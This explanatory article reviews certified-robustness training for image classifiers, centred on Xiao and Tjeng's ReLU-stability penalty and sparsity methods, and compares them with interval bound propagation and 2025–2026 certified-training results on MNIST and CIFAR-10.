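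CIFAR-10 is the most direct measure of progress since Tjeng's paper. At ε = 2/255, the network he tested labelled about 61% of images correctly, and his verifier proved about 50% robust. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University has since trained a network that labels 83.54% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% robust, with 6.58% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of Kaulen's network is slightly more accurate, at 85.37%, but α,β-CROWN proved only 60.28% robust and left 14.33% undecided. The true share of robust images is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one, so even the best verifier of 2026 can't establish which is more robust.

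## The training paper with Xiao, Shafiullah and Madry

How a network is trained affects how long it takes to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore trained networks to be easy to verify as well as robust, an approach they call co-design. Xiao is the first author and Tjeng the second, and the paper has no further breakdown of credit. The verifier is Tjeng's, though the code is on the GitHub account of Madry's laboratory.

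Other groups already trained networks to suit a particular incomplete verifier, but the proofs then tend to work only for that pairing of network and verifier. When Raghunathan's group applied its verifier to a network that Kolter and Wong had trained for theirs, it proved fewer than 10% of images robust, and the reverse test went just as badly. Xiao and colleagues wanted changes that anyone could add to ordinary adversarial training to speed up any complete verifier built on linear or mixed-integer programming.

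### Sparse weights

An appendix to the verifier paper already contains part of the idea. Tjeng and his co-authors noticed that many weights in Raghunathan's 500-ReLU network, the slowest one they tested, were close to zero. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in the hidden layer and the smallest 25% in the output layer to zero, then scaled up the rest to compensate. The upper bound on adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, and the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

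The verifier could determine for more images whether an adversarial example existed when it ran on the sparse network. These bounds do not show that the sparse network is more robust, because they belong to two different networks, and its lower bound was slightly higher, at 15.03% against 14.36%. Zeroing 90% of the hidden layer's weights made verification even faster, but the verifier then found adversarial examples for 17.97% of images, and ordinary error rose to 4.93%.

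The training paper implements two suggestions from the end of the verifier paper: a more principled way to make weights sparse, and a training penalty that would increase the number of stable ReLUs.

To make the weights sparse, Xiao and colleagues used L1 regularisation, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the quantity that training minimises. This pushes many weights towards zero. Adversarial training already has this effect to some extent. In a linear network, the worst allowed change raises pixels with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such changes therefore favours a small sum.

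On an MNIST network trained only against PGD at ε = 0.1, the verifier had an hour for each of the first 100 test images. It proved 19 robust, found adversarial examples for 4, and ran out of time on the other 77. With L1 regularisation and every weight smaller than 0.001 set to zero, it proved 89.13% of all 10,000 test images robust, with only 120 seconds for each. Ordinary accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%.

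Xiao and colleagues credit sparsity for this, since it leaves fewer variables in each linear program. But L1 regularisation also cut the average number of unstable ReLUs from 1,518 to 505, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from sparsity alone. Removing the tiny weights is a cleaner test because it left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, at 503. The average solve time still fell from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds, and the share of images proved robust rose from 82.17% to 89.13%.

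They also pruned ReLUs directly. If fewer than 10% of training images switched a ReLU on, they replaced it with zero, and if fewer than 10% switched it off, they let its input pass through unchanged. This raised the share proved robust to 91.58%. They used the resulting network as the control for the rest of the paper.

### The penalty for unstable ReLUs

As in the ReLU encoding, l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. They have the same sign when the ReLU is stable, so multiplying the two signs gives a perfect test. It is no use for training, though, because the result jumps between −1 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, and training needs a slope to follow. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute:

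−tanh(1 + u·l)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Training minimizes the sum of this quantity over all the ReLUs, multiplied by a small weight.

- With bounds of −1 and 2, the ReLU is unstable. The product u·l is −2, and −tanh(−1) is about 0.76, which is a penalty.
- With bounds of 0.5 and 2, it is stable. The product is 1, and −tanh(2) is about −0.96, which is a reward.

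The penalty curve flattens at both ends. With bounds of −10 and 10, the penalty is almost exactly 1 and its slope is almost zero. It therefore has little effect on ReLUs that are very far from stable and acts mostly on those near the border.

Training requires computing these bounds repeatedly for every ReLU and every image, and linear programming is too slow for that. So Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, and tightened the bounds by cancelling terms that pass through ReLUs already known to be on.

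Their example has one input, z, between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs that receive z + 2 and −z + 2. The network adds the ReLUs' outputs, which lie between 2 and 3 and between 1 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5. But neither ReLU's input can be negative, so both ReLUs are always on and pass their inputs through unchanged. The sum is (z + 2) + (−z + 2), which is exactly 4.

The improvement is large in deeper layers. In the third layer of the MNIST network trained with the penalty at ε = 0.1, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by 128.5%, and the improved version by 29.4%. With an overestimate, the penalty still covers every unstable ReLU, but it also covers some stable ones, which can restrict the network for no benefit. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, MNIST networks trained with the plain bounds ended up with lower provable adversarial accuracy than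 the controls. The improved bounds need more memory, so Xiao and colleagues used the plain ones for their larger networks.

### What the penalty bought

Each cell below gives the control's result, then the result with the penalty. Accuracy under PGD is the share of images that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

| Test set and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Provable adversarial accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) |
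|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 93.14% → 93.14% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 |
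| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster counting only the main solve, and 2.4 to 3 times faster including the time the verifier spends finding bounds. However, an image that runs out of time counts as only 120 seconds, which makes the controls look faster than they are.

The higher provable accuracy on MNIST doesn't show that the networks became more robust. At ε = 0.1, the verifier found enough adversarial examples to show that the control is robust on at most 94.45% of images, so the true figure is between 91.58% and 94.45%. For the network with the penalty, it is between 94.33% and 94.38%. The entire gain could come from images on which the control was already robust but the verifier ran out of time. The gain is still useful if the aim is a proof, and the penalty reduced ordinary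 accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The trade-off is much worse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Provable accuracy nearly tripled, but the network misclassified ten percentage points more of the unchanged images. It also did worse under PGD, and the verifier found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy to 22.74%. The control's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

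A user who only wants correct labels, or resistance to known attacks, would choose the control. The penalty makes sense for a user who can act only on proved answers, but even that user gets a proof for just one image in five. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right on 10% of them, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its provable accuracy is also 10%, higher than the control's 7.09%. A variant trained with the plain interval bounds looks like a better compromise, with 46.19% ordinary accuracy and 18.90% provable accuracy.

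At ε = 2/255 the penalty did little good, costing 3.5 points of ordinary accuracy for 0.4 points of provable accuracy.

The penalty changes both what the network computes and how many ReLUs are unstable, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of stability. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool that comes closer to isolating it, Relusplitter by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, which rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with fewer stable ReLUs. The 2026 verifier competition uses it to make old problems harder.

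### Rival methods

Xiao and colleagues compared their networks with those of three groups that trained on bounds from incomplete verifiers. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, all three beat the new method's 94.33%, with Matthew Mirman's group highest at 96.60%. At ε = 0.3, the new method's 80.68% was far above the 56.90% of Wong's group. Xiao and colleagues call this the best result yet in their introduction, but their comparison lists 82.00% for Mirman's group. That figure comes from only 500 images, so the difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

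Competing methods did clearly better on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, Wong's network had 53.89% provable accuracy and also labelled more unchanged images correctly. At 8/255, Mirman's group reported 35.20% provable and 54.20% ordinary accuracy, again on 500 images and with a slightly smaller ε. Neither the sample size nor the smaller ε is enough to explain a lead of 15 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than it has after training with their penalty.

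The penalty also doesn't measure whether the network gives the correct label, since a network can have only stable ReLUs and still give the wrong one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) raised a similar objection in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, noting that the method gives no meaningful measure of provable accuracy during training.

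Gowal's group proposed an alternative, interval bound propagation, which trains on the labels directly. It passes the whole box of allowed images through the network using interval arithmetic, which gives a range for each label's score. It then trains the network to choose the correct label even when that label gets its lowest score and every other label gets its highest. Imposing this requirement in full from the start makes training unstable, so the group raised ε gradually from zero and kept part of the training on unchanged images.

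They reached 91.95% provable accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, compared with Xiao's 80.68%, and 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They checked these results with Tjeng's mixed-integer formulation. Some of their networks were much larger than Xiao's, so the training method is not the only difference.

The complete verifier added little at that ε. Interval arithmetic alone proved 31.56% of the CIFAR-10 images robust, less than half a percentage point below the complete verifier's figure. The crudest bounds in the field are nearly sufficient if the network is trained to suit them. At 2/255, however, the complete verifier raised the share of images proved robust from 44.12% to 50.02%.

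### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this line of work certified training, and most leading methods still use interval bounds. Tighter bounds generally make worse training signals. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds being relatively smooth and therefore easier to optimise.

However, training on interval bounds alone constrains a network too much and greatly lowers its ordinary accuracy. Newer methods therefore mix two losses, one from an adversarial attack and one from the interval bounds. The attack underestimates the worst case, the bounds overestimate it, and a single setting controls the balance. Networks trained this way are less tightly fitted to interval arithmetic, so a complete verifier has to finish the proofs.

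*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the attack part with imitation of a "teacher", a network of the same design trained only against attacks. De Palma's method also learns from such a teacher, but copies its internal features instead of its final scores. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, including Kaulen's from the 2026 competition.

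| Training method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Provable, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Provable, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2018 | 61.12% | 45.93% | 40.45% | 20.27% |
| Interval bound propagation, retuned in 2025 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| De Palma, 2026 | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Kaulen, 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

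The recent networks are larger than Xiao's, and Kaulen allowed more time per image, so not all of the improvement comes from better training. Even so, the progress at 2/255 is substantial. At 8/255, provable accuracy has hardly improved on well-tuned interval bound propagation. The exception is SortNet, which reached 40.39% with a design that has no ReLUs and limits how fast its output can change.

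Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, came to much the same view after retuning four methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and provable accuracy. They found only marginal gains at larger ε since interval bound propagation was introduced, but larger gains than previously reported at small ε. They also point out that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. Their own results were always worse when they tuned on separate images instead, so published figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The settings they tuned still include L1 regularisation, the simplest part of Xiao's recipe.

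Making a network provably robust still lowers its ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the teacher network that Melis and colleagues used labels 73.55% of unchanged images correctly and withstands a strong set of attacks on 41.99%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained from it has an ordinary accuracy 20 points lower and withstands the same attacks on 36.69% of images, but the verifier can prove nearly all of those robust.
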